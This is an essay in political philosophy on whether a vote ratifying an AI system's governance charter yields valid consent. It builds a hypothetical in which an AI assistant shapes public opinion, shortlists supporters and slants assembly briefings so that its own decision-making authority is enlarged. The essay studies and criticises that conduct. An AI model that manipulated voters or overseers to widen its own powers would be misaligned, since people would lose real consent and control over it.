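# Consent to AI governance when the AI has shaped the electorate

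## What does it mean for people to consent to how an AI system is governed?

AI governance is the set of rules that determine what an AI system may do, who controls it and who can change those rules. Companies and governments mostly write these rules themselves, but some developers have begun to ask the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among them. Unlike a company's own decision, a public vote seems to offer the consent of the people who will live under the rules. That consent becomes doubtful when the AI system has already influenced the voters or helped to choose them.

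In what follows, the governed system is the AI system whose rules people are voting on, and the charter is those rules. The ratifying assembly is the group whose vote stands for the public's consent to the charter.

### Consent as an act

Consent is an act that gives others a permission or authority they would otherwise lack. In *Consent and Normativity*, Hurtig observes that philosophers and the general public agree almost universally that valid consent makes it permissible for another person to do something that was impermissible before. For example, a patient's consent allows a surgeon to make an incision that would otherwise be an assault.

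The political version of the idea comes from the social contract tradition. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people are naturally free from anyone else's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that Locke's contract transfers individuals' existing authority to a political body rather than creating new authority, and that the transfer works only if they consent.

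In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) offers a strict definition of consent: giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act, and taking on an obligation not to interfere. In his example, the chairman of a board proposes moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. By staying silent, the members have consented. The chairman now has a right to reschedule the meeting, and the members have a duty to attend on Tuesday, even if they would prefer another day.

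In another sense of the word, which Simmons calls "attitudinal," consenting to something means only approving of it. Approval of this kind creates no rights or obligations. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons gives the example of someone who would gladly have bought a piece of land last year had he known it was for sale, but who does not owe the owner the price today. Not all philosophers draw the line so firmly. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) lists among the live debates whether a mental attitude can be enough to release another person from a duty. That debate matters little for a political vote, since raising a hand is plainly an act. But on the strict view, a poll in which 70% of the public like an AI system gives its developer no authority over anybody.

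The political theorist John Plamenatz held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons disagrees, arguing that most people vote with little awareness of doing anything so momentous and with no intention of consenting to anything. He allows that voting could be a sign of consent under special arrangements. A ratification vote looks like such an arrangement, because the ballot asks whether to hand over authority and the voters know it.

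Majority decisions are harder to justify by consent. If people can lose their natural freedom only by their own consent, a vote of 51 to 50 does not obviously bind the 50 who voted against, let alone the millions who did not vote. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau seem to have thought that the founders of a state first agree unanimously to let the majority choose its government. The majority's authority then rests on everyone's earlier personal consent. Few citizens of real states have ever given such consent, which is partly why many theorists look for other grounds of obligation, as Simmons (2019) reports in *Obligation, political*.

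### Legitimacy and the belief in it

An arrangement is legitimate if it has the moral standing to rule or bind people. Belief in legitimacy is people's observable acceptance of an arrangement as rightful, whether or not it is. The sociologist Max Weber based his account of authority on this belief, which people may hold because an order is old, because they have faith in a leader, or because they trust the legality of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this approach suits social science because faith in an order explains patterns of behaviour that are more stable than those that come from self-interest or habit.

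People's faith in a political order does not show that the order deserves it. Simmons points out that if subjects' loyalty were enough to make a state legitimate, a state could gain authority by misleading or indoctrinating them, or simply because they were stupid. He mentions a political prisoner who, after long brainwashing, feels exactly the obligations that his tormentors wanted him to feel. Nobody would infer that he has those obligations. The argument is about states, but it applies with little change to any power that can influence people's opinions.

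Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, apply the distinction to automated decision systems, software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as bail or university admission. They expect belief and moral standing to diverge in such cases. The more an institution becomes part of daily life, the more reluctant people are to reconsider whether it should have its power. Automated systems also seem objective, and companies often keep their workings secret. The public has misjudged ordinary firms too, thinking well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt still see value in studying belief, because public acceptance is a rough guide to legitimacy in some cases and campaigners can pressure a company by withdrawing it.

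The political theorist David Beetham takes a position in between. He holds that power over people is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", and not merely because they believe it is legitimate. This standard is stricter than Weber's. However, it offers weaker protection when the power has helped form the beliefs that are supposed to justify it.

### When consent is valid

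A person can say yes and still not give binding consent. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), in an entry also by Simmons, sorts the conditions under five heads:

- Knowledge: consent may fail to bind someone whom others have misled, or who lacks a crucial fact through no negligence of her own.
- Intention: she must mean to give consent and so to change who may do what.
- Competence: immaturity, insanity or drunkenness can rule it out.
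- Voluntariness: the other side must not extract the consent by coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage.
- Content: most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave.

Consent is voluntary only if people have a real option to refuse. Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if dissent is reasonably easy and does not bring disaster on the dissenter. If a chairman tells objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, the board's silence is not consent, but a member's nervousness about speaking up would not invalidate consent. Stone and Mittelstadt look at the alternatives people have. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use the risk-scoring tool, and a parent may know of a school that admits pupils without an algorithm but find it too far away. People with little money have fewer alternatives, so a consent standard will fail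 most often for them.

An AI system that talks to voters every day could weaken several of these conditions without threatening or lying to anyone. Knowledge is the most vulnerable of them. A briefing may contain only true statements and still omit the one drawback that would have changed a reader's mind, and the reader cannot easily notice the omission. She may also not know that the system wrote the briefing, which seems crucial when the vote is about that system's powers.

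Undue influence can make consent involuntary without force or falsehood. The familiar case is a trusted adviser who steers a dependent client towards a decision that benefits the adviser. It is unclear how much steering is too much. Simmons says of voluntariness in general that there are obvious cases on either side of a "very fuzzy line", and a year of useful conversations with an assistant is not an obvious case. Dependence may also weaken the option to refuse, because people who rely on a system for their work and their medical questions may feel that voting against it puts their own affairs at risk, even if nobody has suggested this.

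AI influence is less of a threat to the competence and intention conditions. Adults who consult an assistant every day are still competent, and an argument that they are not would also disqualify them from voting in ordinary elections. The content condition limits what people can consent to, whether or not anything has influenced them. Locke thought that nobody could, by his own consent, put himself under another's absolute and arbitrary power. On that view, a charter that granted unlimited authority would fail however well people understood it. Simmons is uneasy about such limits, which strike him as a form of the paternalism that consent theorists set out to oppose.

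John Rawls, the American political philosopher, argued that unjust institutions are a kind of extortion and that consent to them does not bind. Simmons replies that a promise to a villain can bind, because the villain's character does not make the promise involuntary. If Simmons is right, a critic of a vote on AI governance has to show that the AI's influence affected the act of consent, and cannot rely only on the faults of the system or its developer.

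### What the charter does, and who is behind the influence

A charter may restrict an AI system, for instance by forbidding it to recommend candidates during an election. It may also give the system authority over people, for instance by letting it decide who receives a benefit and requiring applicants to accept the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies how groups could control AI development through collective choice. It begins with whether anyone should build and deploy a system for a given use at all. If the public decides against the system, the developer and some willing users lose a freedom, but the decision places nobody under the system's authority.

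Consent therefore matters much more for grants of power than for restrictions on it. A defective vote for a restriction leaves citizens with every right they had before, whereas a defective vote for a grant means that somebody is exercising power over them without being entitled to it. Actual charters will mix the two. A rule that the system may stop a payment only after a human review reads as a limit, but it also authorises the system to stop payments. Ovadya and colleagues use the term "scope of authority" for the powers that a body holds, the domain in which it holds them and any outside constraints. A clause that enlarges this scope is a grant, even if it is worded as a restriction.

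Someone must hold the authority that a charter grants, and the AI system may be the wrong candidate. Stone and Mittelstadt locate the power in the people and firms who design, deploy and use a system. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, likewise treat AI systems as mediators of political power rather than moral agents, though they suggest that later work might treat these systems as actors in the social contract. On this view, a charter that widens a system's authority gives more authority to whoever controls the system.

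A developer may use its system to influence voters by instructing it to present the charter favourably. The system may also present the charter favourably without anyone intending it, because of a habit of emphasis it picked up in training. The difference matters for the validity of the consent as well as for blame. Undue influence is ordinarily something one party does to another, so the term fits a developer's campaign but fits an accident of training badly. The knowledge condition in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, protects people who blamelessly lack a crucial fact, whether or not anyone set out to deceive them. An unplanned slant in a briefing can leave them just as ignorant as a planned one.

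### The assembly of 101

In a fictional country, most adults use the same AI assistant every day. The assistant currently only advises officials on matters such as welfare payments and school places, but a proposed charter would give it the authority to make binding decisions. A majority of a ratifying assembly of 101 citizens approves the charter. If the public were asked without the assistant's influence on the question, 40% would approve.

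Luck is a poor explanation of the result. If a fair lottery filled the 101 seats and the members voted as they would have answered the independent question, about 40 of them would vote yes on average, and a majority would turn up roughly one time in fifty. The case has three variants, each with a different explanation:

- Selection influence is influence on who sits in the assembly, with nobody's mind changed. The assistant shortlisted the members, and supporters of the charter were far more common on the shortlist than in the country.
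- Preference influence is influence on what the members, or the public they come from, believe and want. A fair lottery chose the members, but the assistant had shaped opinion over the previous year. A poll today would find more than 40% in favour, and the 40% is what the public would have said without that year of influence.
- Process influence is influence on the agenda, briefing, facilitation, summaries or drafting of the assembly. The lottery was fair and the members arrived with the same range of views as the public. The assistant then wrote their briefings and the summaries of their discussions.

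The assistant does not threaten anyone or state a falsehood in any of the variants. Officials count the votes honestly, and if voters reject the charter, the assistant's present role stays as it is. The public has agreed beforehand to let a fairly run assembly decide. This last assumption is generous, because citizens have rarely agreed to anything like it, but without it the vote might fail to establish consent for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

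The 40% figure is included as evidence that the assistant's influence decided the outcome. It measures an attitude, which on the strict view neither gives nor refuses consent. The gap between 40% and a majority also doesn't void the vote by itself, because people are entitled to change their minds in an assembly, and there would be little point in holding one if they couldn't.

The question here is whether a majority vote in each variant gives the charter an authority it lacked before. Someone could establish whether the charter is a good one and whether the country will live with it peacefully without learning anything about consent.

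## Why might acceptance not count when the power being judged produced it?

Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a power does not count in its favour if that same power made them accept it. He developed the idea in *Truth and truthfulness* (2002) and gave it a larger political role in "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory" (in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005; reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*). Williams was thinking of states that indoctrinate people. If his idea also holds for an AI system that persuades people to accept it, the vote of the assembly of 101 does not count in the system's favour, even if the votes are counted honestly.

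### Williams's argument

Williams starts with the question of how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation, which he takes from Hobbes and calls the first political question. People cannot settle anything else about their common life until they have some answer to it. A state can provide one, but a state that rules by terror has become part of the problem it was meant to solve. Rulers must therefore explain to the people they rule how the solution differs from the problem, and they cannot simply say that they won. Williams calls this requirement the basic legitimation demand.

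The demand covers every subject, and he uses ancient Sparta to explain why. The Spartans openly regarded the Helots, whom they held in slavery, as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials taking office renewed a declaration of war on them. The Spartans claimed no authority over the Helots, so a Helot revolt was just one side in a war fighting back. But if A coerces B and also says that B would be wrong to resist, A claims to be more than the stronger party and owes B a justification. A state makes this claim about everyone it governs, so it owes a justification to each of them, including those who do worst under it.

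For Williams, a justification of power must make sense to the people subject to it, given their history and beliefs, as a ground of authority and not merely as an account of who is stronger. Complaints are a poor guide to whether it does, because somebody always has a grievance, and people who have none may be content because of the power itself, since coercion can train people to accept it. Williams therefore adds the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a justification counts for nothing if it was "produced by the coercive power" that the justification is meant to support. His easy case is a racial or sexual hierarchy whose victims have come to believe the official reasons for it.

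He defends the principle only briefly, but it follows closely from something he treats as an axiom, that might does not make right. If acceptance helped to justify a power even when that power had produced it, any ruler strong enough to control the schools and newspapers could use that strength to acquire a justification, which the axiom rules out.

In his earlier book, Williams describes the same failure from the believer's side, as Aytac (2022) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. Williams imagines disadvantaged people asking how they came to think their society is just. They learned it from instructors, whom they trust because they think the system that appointed them is just, but they think that because the instructors taught them so. They then look for an independent way to assess the instructors. If they discover that somebody's power is the "sole reason" they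 accept the claim that their society is just, they have no reason to go on accepting it.

### Does a freely used assistant fall under the principle?

Nobody in the country of the 101 has to use the assistant, and the assistant threatens no one, so its influence is not coercive in the ordinary sense. Williams grants that argument has a force of its own, but he insists that listening is different from being hit, and he had little patience with the view that all argument is really force. By that distinction, people who read a case for the charter on their phones and find it convincing are listening.

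Williams takes a broader view of coercion elsewhere in his work. According to Aytac, he thought the term could plausibly cover restrictions that nobody intended, and also the loss of a person's capacity to make informed decisions because someone has kept them from hearing of other options. This is closer to the assistant's case. If most people learned about the charter only from the assistant, and it never mentioned the case against, they would have suffered a loss of this kind. The description does not really fit as long as opponents can publish and people can easily read them. Williams makes a related argument that citizens need free speech, in the first instance, to find out whether their state is meeting the legitimation demand at all.

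The principle also concerns acceptance produced by the very power that needs justifying. The charter would create a coercive power, at least in the sense that the state would enforce the assistant's decisions about welfare payments and school places. But that power does not exist when the assembly votes. The assistant influenced people earlier, through its everyday role as an adviser, so the principle as Williams worded it has to be extended to cover the case. It would still be pedantic to excuse the power because the persuasion came before the coercion, especially when the same developer is behind both.

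The phrase "sole reason" narrows Williams's test further. A member who votes yes after reading the assistant's briefing can probably explain her vote by saying that the present system is slow and that officials treat similar applicants differently. She may have learned this from the assistant, but she can check it, and if it is true she has a reason to support the charter that does not depend on who told her. About 40 of the 101 members would have voted yes without the assistant's influence, and a majority is 51, so the assistant had to win over only about eleven people. It can therefore decide the result even though most yes voters easily pass the test.

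The principle does not apply where the assistant drew up the shortlist, because each supporter in the room already believed in the charter. The assistant produced a majority by choosing whom to list, but it did not produce anyone's acceptance.

Williams admits that the difficulty is deciding what counts as "produced by" in the relevant sense. He also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so acceptance that a power partly produced might count for less rather than nothing. As he wrote it, then, the principle discounts the acceptance of a population that an assistant has cut off from every other source of information, but it gives little guidance on ordinary persuasion. His critics disagree about whether it should give more.

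### Faulty reasoning and domination

Aytac doubts that the principle detects domination, as Williams wanted it to. Williams was a political realist, a theorist who tries to judge politics by standards that arise within politics rather than by outside moral principles. His standard was the difference between political rule and domination. Aytac argues that the principle instead detects a mistake in reasoning, in which people trust a source because it vouches for itself. This mistake often accompanies domination but can occur without it.

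In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This gives everybody else, the insiders, a strong sense of shared identity with her, and out of loyalty they accept her justification of her rule. He draws on social identity theory, in which psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the division between groups is trivial. The ruler's power has produced the insiders' acceptance, so the principle disqualifies it. But the people she coerces are the outsiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who sees the police arrest a violent man and starts going out late at night. She may grow careless and underestimate other dangers. The arrest has influenced her, and even left her with false beliefs, but the police have not dominated her.

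One could reply that the ruler has deprived the insiders of an unbiased view. Aytac answers that the ruler may well share their bias, in which case she has no advantage over them. A manipulator does have an advantage, because he knows what he is hiding.

He therefore proposes a revised principle, under which acceptance does not count when the power being judged is solely responsible for it and is also exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. Censorship is his model of the indirect case. A state intimidates independent media and then exploits its informational advantage over its citizens. The citizens can no longer make an informed choice, and the state can deliberately steer them. All of this rests on an original act of coercion.

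A developer that tells its assistant to leave out the charter's drawbacks would partly fit this model, because users would lose some capacity for informed choice and the developer would be steering them on purpose. But there is no original act of coercion, such as shutting down a newspaper. An unintended slant from training fits even less well, since the developer may be as misled as its users. The vote therefore seems even less likely to fail the revised principle than Williams's own.

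This result is sensible for Aytac's purpose, a minimal theory of when a state dominates its subjects, but it is less satisfying as an account of consent. Voters who reason badly because they lack a crucial fact may fail to consent even if nobody dominates them. But bad reasoning does not always invalidate consent. If a man buys a house because it reminds him of his grandmother's, the sale is still valid. His bad reasoning becomes a problem for the sale if the seller encouraged it by hiding the damp.

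### Judges in their own case

Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, keeps the idea that such acceptance rests on faulty reasoning but drops the requirement that the power be coercive. He thinks the word "coercion" is misleading because it suggests violence or the threat of it, when the problem is power of any kind. In his view, powerful people should not influence a culture in ways that let them judge their own affairs. The belief that father knows best is unreliable if people hold it because they grew up in families that fathers ran. His main analogy is academic publishing. A scholar might be the best critic of her own paper, but an editor who knowingly relied on her own referee report on it would be reckless, because that procedure doesn't tend to give accurate results, even if this particular report is correct.

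Rossi uses this idea to fix a familiar way of studying legitimacy. Political scientists can measure how closely rulers follow the values of the people they rule, but the rulers may have taught people those values. Rossi proposes that researchers trace where a belief in legitimacy came from and discount it if it is largely the product of the power it supports. He mentions that historical and ethnographic evidence easily refuted the stories about ethnic origins that officially supported apartheid in South Africa.

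Rossi suggests that beliefs count if they survive the filter, because the people who live under a power are best placed to understand what it does. He offers this last step more as a question for further research than as a firm thesis.

The filter fits the assistant much better than Williams's wording does. When the assistant writes the assembly's briefing on a charter that would enlarge its own role, it is much like an author refereeing her own paper, even if the members read the briefing willingly. Rossi expects those in power to distort people's view of society "deliberately or not", so a slant in the system's favour would be grounds for suspicion even if nobody planned it. A slant against the system would be an error, but not a case of power justifying itself.

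This test may discount too many cases of acceptance. People learn most of what they believe about their society from that society, and Rossi concedes that they often do so without any fault in their reasoning. He therefore reserves suspicion for cases in which power is very unequal, but he does not say how unequal it must be. He also accepts that his view is, crudely, an argument against hierarchy that calls everything into question, including states and families. Matt Sleat, another realist, objects that power is inescapable in politics. More broadly, any view of this type faces the worry that every preference has a history somebody could object to.

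Rossi claims only that discrediting a belief with the filter gives people some reason to withdraw their support, though other reasons may outweigh it. Discrediting the belief does not show that the institution is bad. Inferring that would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's disreputable origin as proof that nothing else could support it.

### Can power ever legitimate itself?

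Realists commonly accept the maxim that power cannot legitimate itself, but they disagree about what it rules out. Cozzaglio and Greene (2019), in *Can power be self‐legitimating?*, think that Weber's account already satisfies it. On their reading, rulers must uphold the values behind their claim to rule and take responsibility for the means they use. Subjects can criticise a ruler who fails at either, however strong he is. Williams wanted more than this, but Cozzaglio and Greene argue that he could not get it on realist grounds alone.

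According to Rossi, who sets out their case in detail, they accept that a power may produce its own acceptance and still be legitimate. That is compatible with the maxim if a ruler may shape what people believe but must then live up to it. They consider three ways in which Williams could defend his stricter principle:

- He could say that it is wrong to use power to influence people's beliefs, but this is a moral claim of the kind realists try to do without.
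- He could say that self-produced acceptance is incompatible with genuine political rule, but this assumes what he needs to show.
- He could say that such a power has not really solved the first political question, which is hard to establish when it plainly keeps order.

Rossi agrees with them about the first two and defends the third. He argues that when a power has distorted people's picture of society, they cannot tell whether they live under political rule or under a disguised war that one side has won. The political theorist Glen Newey is more sceptical of the entire approach. He argues that political life constantly raises doubts about whether justifications legitimate anything and never finally settles them, so justification cannot be what separates politics from force.

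Much of this dispute is about whether the principle can do without morality, but someone who believes in consent has no reason to want it to. The idea that people are naturally free from one another's authority is itself a moral premise, and anyone who starts from it can take the first of the three routes and say that a party seeking authority over people wrongs them by manufacturing their agreement. Cozzaglio and Greene's standard is still useful as a minimum. A developer that advertises its assistant as impartial and then lets it slant a briefing about its own powers has fallen short of the value it appealed to, whatever the public has come to accept.

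### What a shaped vote shows about the charter

Two complaints about the assembly's vote are easy to confuse. One is that the vote is poor evidence that the charter is good. The other is that the vote gives no one authority, even if the charter is good.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the complaint about evidence precise. Take a good charter to be one that would leave people better off than the present arrangement. Then

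odds that the charter is good after a yes vote = odds before the vote × (share of good charters the assembly passes ÷ share of bad charters it passes).

Suppose an observer is 50% confident that a charter is good, which is odds of one to one. If an independent assembly passes 80% of good charters and 20% of bad ones, its yes vote multiplies those odds by four and raises the observer's confidence to 80%. Now suppose the assistant has shaped the assembly so that it passes 95% of good charters and 90% of bad ones. A yes vote then multiplies the odds by only 1.06 and raises confidence to about 51%. The shaped assembly approves more of the good charters than the independent one does, but its approval is nearly worthless as evidence because it approves bad charters almost as often as good ones.

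An observer may not know whether the AI shaped the assembly. If she thinks it equally likely that it did or didn't, whatever the quality of the charter, a yes vote leaves her about 61% confident that the charter is good. Suspicion alone therefore removes much of the evidence the vote could have given her.

Approval is worth more when it goes against the influencer's interest. Suppose a different charter would restrict the assistant, and the assistant pushes the assembly to reject it. How informative a yes vote is depends on how the influence has affected the members. It may have impaired their judgement as badly as in the previous case, so that they pass 10% of good restrictions and 5% of bad ones. Or they may still tell good from bad quite well but be harder to convince, passing 40% of good restrictions and 4% of bad ones. These percentages are invented, like the earlier ones, but they make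 a good restriction twice as likely to pass as a bad one in the first case and ten times as likely in the second.

| Assembly | Passes good charters | Passes bad charters | Confidence after a yes | Confidence after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Shaped in favour | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Shaped against, judgement blurred | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| Shaped against, judgement intact | 40% | 4% | 91% | 38% |

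When people vote for a measure against the influencer's wishes, their approval is more informative than if they had gone along with the pressure, even if their judgement is blurred. If their judgement is intact, their approval is also more informative than an independent assembly's, because only a strong case would overcome the pressure. An editor could reason the same way about a referee report that an author wrote on their own paper and that recommended rejection. In practice, it is hard to know what the influencer wants. A developer may quietly favour a mild restriction because it heads off a severe one or burdens a smaller rival, and in that case public approval of the restriction is not against the developer's interest.

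Anthropic reasons similarly in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants its AI model to have. The roles are reversed here, since the AI gives the approval and the developer has shaped that approval. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document influences Claude's endorsement of it, so the company does not treat the endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. It does want to know where Claude disagrees. This seems reasonable given the table, where a no from an assembly shaped to approve lowers confidence from 50% to 33%, while a yes barely changes it. Anthropic's point is about evidence, which is a separate matter from whether Claude's agreement could give the company a permission it would otherwise lack.

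### Why weak evidence does not settle authority

A vote that shows so little about the charter may still authorise it, because people often give valid consent that is no evidence of anything. When the members of Simmons's board silently let the chairman move their meeting to Tuesday, their silence hardly shows that Tuesday is the better day, but the chairman may still move the meeting. Williams similarly remarks that a political decision does not mean the losing side was wrong, only that it has lost. Approval can also be good evidence without conferring authority. A panel of foreign experts might pass 90% of good charters and 10% of bad ones. Its approval would raise an observer's confidence in the charter from 50% to 90%, but would give the charter no authority over anyone.

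The same figures can even describe two assemblies that differ in authority. In one, members pass 95% of good charters and 90% of bad ones because they find the subject dull and are content to let the developer decide. Nobody has influenced them. Their vote is nearly useless as evidence of a charter's quality, but they were free to refuse and chose not to, so it would be odd to say they had not consented. In the other, the assistant produced the same figures by controlling what the members read, and the case against their consent is much stronger. Since the figures are the same, the difference must lie in who or what determined the votes.

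If the party that stands to gain authority can also determine whether a person agrees to it, then that party is in effect granting the authority to itself. This is the nearest thing in Williams to an argument about authority, and it draws on what *Truth and truthfulness* calls the most basic sense of freedom, "not being in the power of another". The argument applies however good the charter is. A surgeon who drugs a patient until she nods and then operates does so without her consent, even if she badly needed the operation.

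This argument is convincing when the control is complete and much less so when the influence is slight. An assistant that gave good reasons, and would have failed to persuade the assembly to accept a worse charter, has not taken the decision away from the members. Pass rates can provide evidence of control. If the members would also have approved a version with no right of appeal after reading similar briefings, something other than the charter's merits was deciding the vote. A critic would still have to show that the assistant was responsible, rather than the members' own indifference, and say how much influence by an interested party is too much. Neither Williams's principle nor Rossi's filter supplies that threshold.

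## If every preference is shaped by something, what is wrong with shaping by the AI?

Every electorate gets many of its opinions from the institutions it votes on. State schools teach children to respect the state's constitution. Parties persuade people to care about the issues they campaign on, and newspapers tell their readers that a free press is valuable. If approval didn't count as consent whenever an institution had helped to form it, hardly any parliament or constitution would have anyone's consent. A defender of the assistant can therefore argue that it did nothing unusual when it spent a year changing minds about the charter.

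The objection also applies to the 40% result that the public would have given without the assistant's influence. Other things would have shaped those views, perhaps employers, relatives or films about robots. Removing the assistant's influence leaves the others in place, so it does not reveal opinions that people formed entirely by themselves. A critic of the vote has to explain what is wrong with the assistant's influence in particular.

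### Where preferences come from

Economists call preferences endogenous when the institution or system that people are judging has shaped those preferences. Standard economic theory assumes that people come to the market with their wants already formed, and that the market satisfies them more or less well. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in a 1998 survey article that markets and other economic institutions also influence people's values, tastes and personalities. If he is right, people may like an institution because they grew up with it, and might have liked a different one just as much.

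Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, describe a walker whose path changes the landscape. He only walks downhill, but some places that were above him sink below him as he goes, so he can end up somewhere that was uphill when he set out. Similarly, a country could let an assistant advise on school places, then draft the decisions, then make them. People might want each step when it came and still end up with an arrangement that most of them opposed at the beginning.

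This is awkward for constitutional political economy, a field whose scholars judge rules by whether the people living under them would agree to them. *Endogenous preferences*, a paper from that field, asks whether economists can still make judgements about welfare if preferences are unstable, depend on context and adapt.

Adaptive preferences are a narrower category. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, takes its title from the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preferences have adapted to the options he has. Elster was writing against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. For such a utilitarian, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, since he doesn't want them. Elster replies that the fox thinks the grapes sour only because he expects to go without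 them, so his opinion is a poor justification for withholding them. The philosopher Richard Holton adds, in his preface to the book, that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so preferences could not help anyone choose between policies.

Most of the assistant's influence is persuasion, which does not take options away. But some of it could work by making an option seem lost. People who expect the assistant to run the welfare office eventually, whatever they say, may talk themselves into liking the idea.

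Elster does not object to every adjustment of this sort. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train herself to want less, which he calls character planning, whereas the fox's preferences change "behind his back". Breakey reports in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would ignore adaptive preferences altogether. Some agree with Elster that these preferences are not autonomous. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen object on other grounds. Their theory judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be, so people's contentment with very little does not show that they have enough.

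*Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in "Preferences and Politics" (1991), rejects the view that a government should base its decisions only on people's private desires. He thinks people's preferences as consumers should sometimes give way, for example when they conflict with the same people's considered judgements about justice, or when they have adapted to unjust conditions. In the country of the 101, then, most adults' daily use of the assistant doesn't show that they support the charter. A person can use it every day and still think, as a citizen, that it should have no power to decide who gets welfare. But Sunstein also thinks that a democratic government may, and sometimes must, intervene in how its citizens form their preferences. His view therefore doesn't support a general ban on shaping, and an official who wanted the charter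 might quote him.

### Representatives who create their own constituents

Lisa Disch, an American political theorist, questions whether politics should answer to prior preferences at all. Almost everyone thinks that representatives should respond to the wishes of the people they represent, a principle Disch calls the "bedrock norm" in her 2021 book *Making Constituencies*. As Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* explains, she argues that the norm assumes citizens settle their preferences before they encounter any candidates, parties or policy proposals. But campaigns do much to form those preferences. A politician who tells a city's tenants that they share a grievance against their landlords helps create the group she then claims to speak for. Leaders and followers keep influencing each other, and often nobody can say where an idea began.

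In an earlier article, *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) describes a dilemma for researchers who expect governments to respond to what people want. They find that what people want depends heavily on context, which makes citizens look incompetent. Disch blames the researchers' expectation rather than mass democracy. In her view, representation mobilises people, and the measure of its legitimacy is reflexivity, which is a property of the whole system rather than of any single politician. Roughly, a system is reflexive if it draws out objections from the people it claims to represent and can change in response.

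On this view, the test of a charter is whether people who dislike it can find one another, object, and get it changed later. A charter doesn't fail this test just because the assistant created some of its supporters, and one that nobody could amend would do badly even if no one had influenced the vote. The assistant might weaken reflexivity without changing any votes. Suppose a mother complains to it about a refused school place and goes away satisfied with its explanation. If ten thousand other parents have the same conversation that week, none of them learns how common the complaint is.

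It is unclear how far Disch's view can go. If representation creates every political preference, voters have no prior wishes or interests for leaders to betray, and it is hard to say what manipulation would be or why some campaigns fail to mobilise anyone. A more moderate version holds that leaders activate concerns people already have in some form. Democracy Paradox reads Disch this way, but concedes that the line between representation and manipulation is not always clear. Its example is Donald Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. His supporters took up the claim and demanded new voting laws, and more responsible Republicans had to choose between going along and defying their own voters. Voters mobilised and leaders were under real pressure to respond, but the process began with a lie. Reflexivity gives people a chance to correct a false belief later, but it does not explain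 what was wrong with how they acquired it.

### Five marks of bad shaping

At least five criteria can separate bad shaping from ordinary teaching and argument. The influence may bypass people's reasoning, it may be hidden, people may reject it once they learn of it, it may come from an interested party, or rivals may be unable to answer it. These criteria are relevant to the year of persuasion and the slanted briefing, but not to the shortlist, which changed nobody's views.

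**Bypassing reasoning.** Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and in the interval the audience wants ice cream without knowing why. If the assistant could do something similar to the members of the assembly, their votes would be suspect. But a briefing that leaves out the charter's main drawback doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. The members read it, weigh the points and draw a sensible conclusion from incomplete information. Treating bypassed reasoning as the mark of wrongful shaping also condemns too much. Colburn notes that hunger and tiredness give people wants without any conscious thought, and nobody considers those wants a threat to autonomy. A member who votes to keep human officials because one of them was once kind to her mother has not reasoned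 much either, but her vote should count.

**Hidden influence.** Almost nobody knows where all their opinions came from, so being unaware of an influence cannot be enough to discredit it. Colburn's narrower idea is that an influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she does not know about it. His model case is the fox, who could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were out of reach. This suggests asking whether the assembly's members would still support the charter if they learned that the assistant had written their briefing and left out the loss of the right to appeal. They might, just as a filmgoer who hears about the adverts may find that she wants ice cream anyway. Colburn would then say that her own reasons explain the preference.

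Colburn's idea is the most useful of the proposals, but it misses influence that is overwhelming and open. An assistant could begin every conversation by announcing that its developer wants the charter to pass, and then argue for it so persistently that people hear little else. Colburn could accept this, because he claims only that the absence of covert influence is necessary for independence, not that it is sufficient. A harder case for him is a father who deliberately loses to his daughter at chess so that she will come to like the game. The trick works only if she doesn't notice it, so by Colburn's definition her first enthusiasm is not fully her own, which seems harsh.

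**Rejection on learning the history.** In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed a test for whether a desire is a person's own. Roughly, it is hers if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process and been able to reflect on it properly. Suppose a member is furious to discover that the assistant spent months working its case for the charter into its answers to her questions about her son's schooling. The test lets her disown her opinion of the charter, which seems right.

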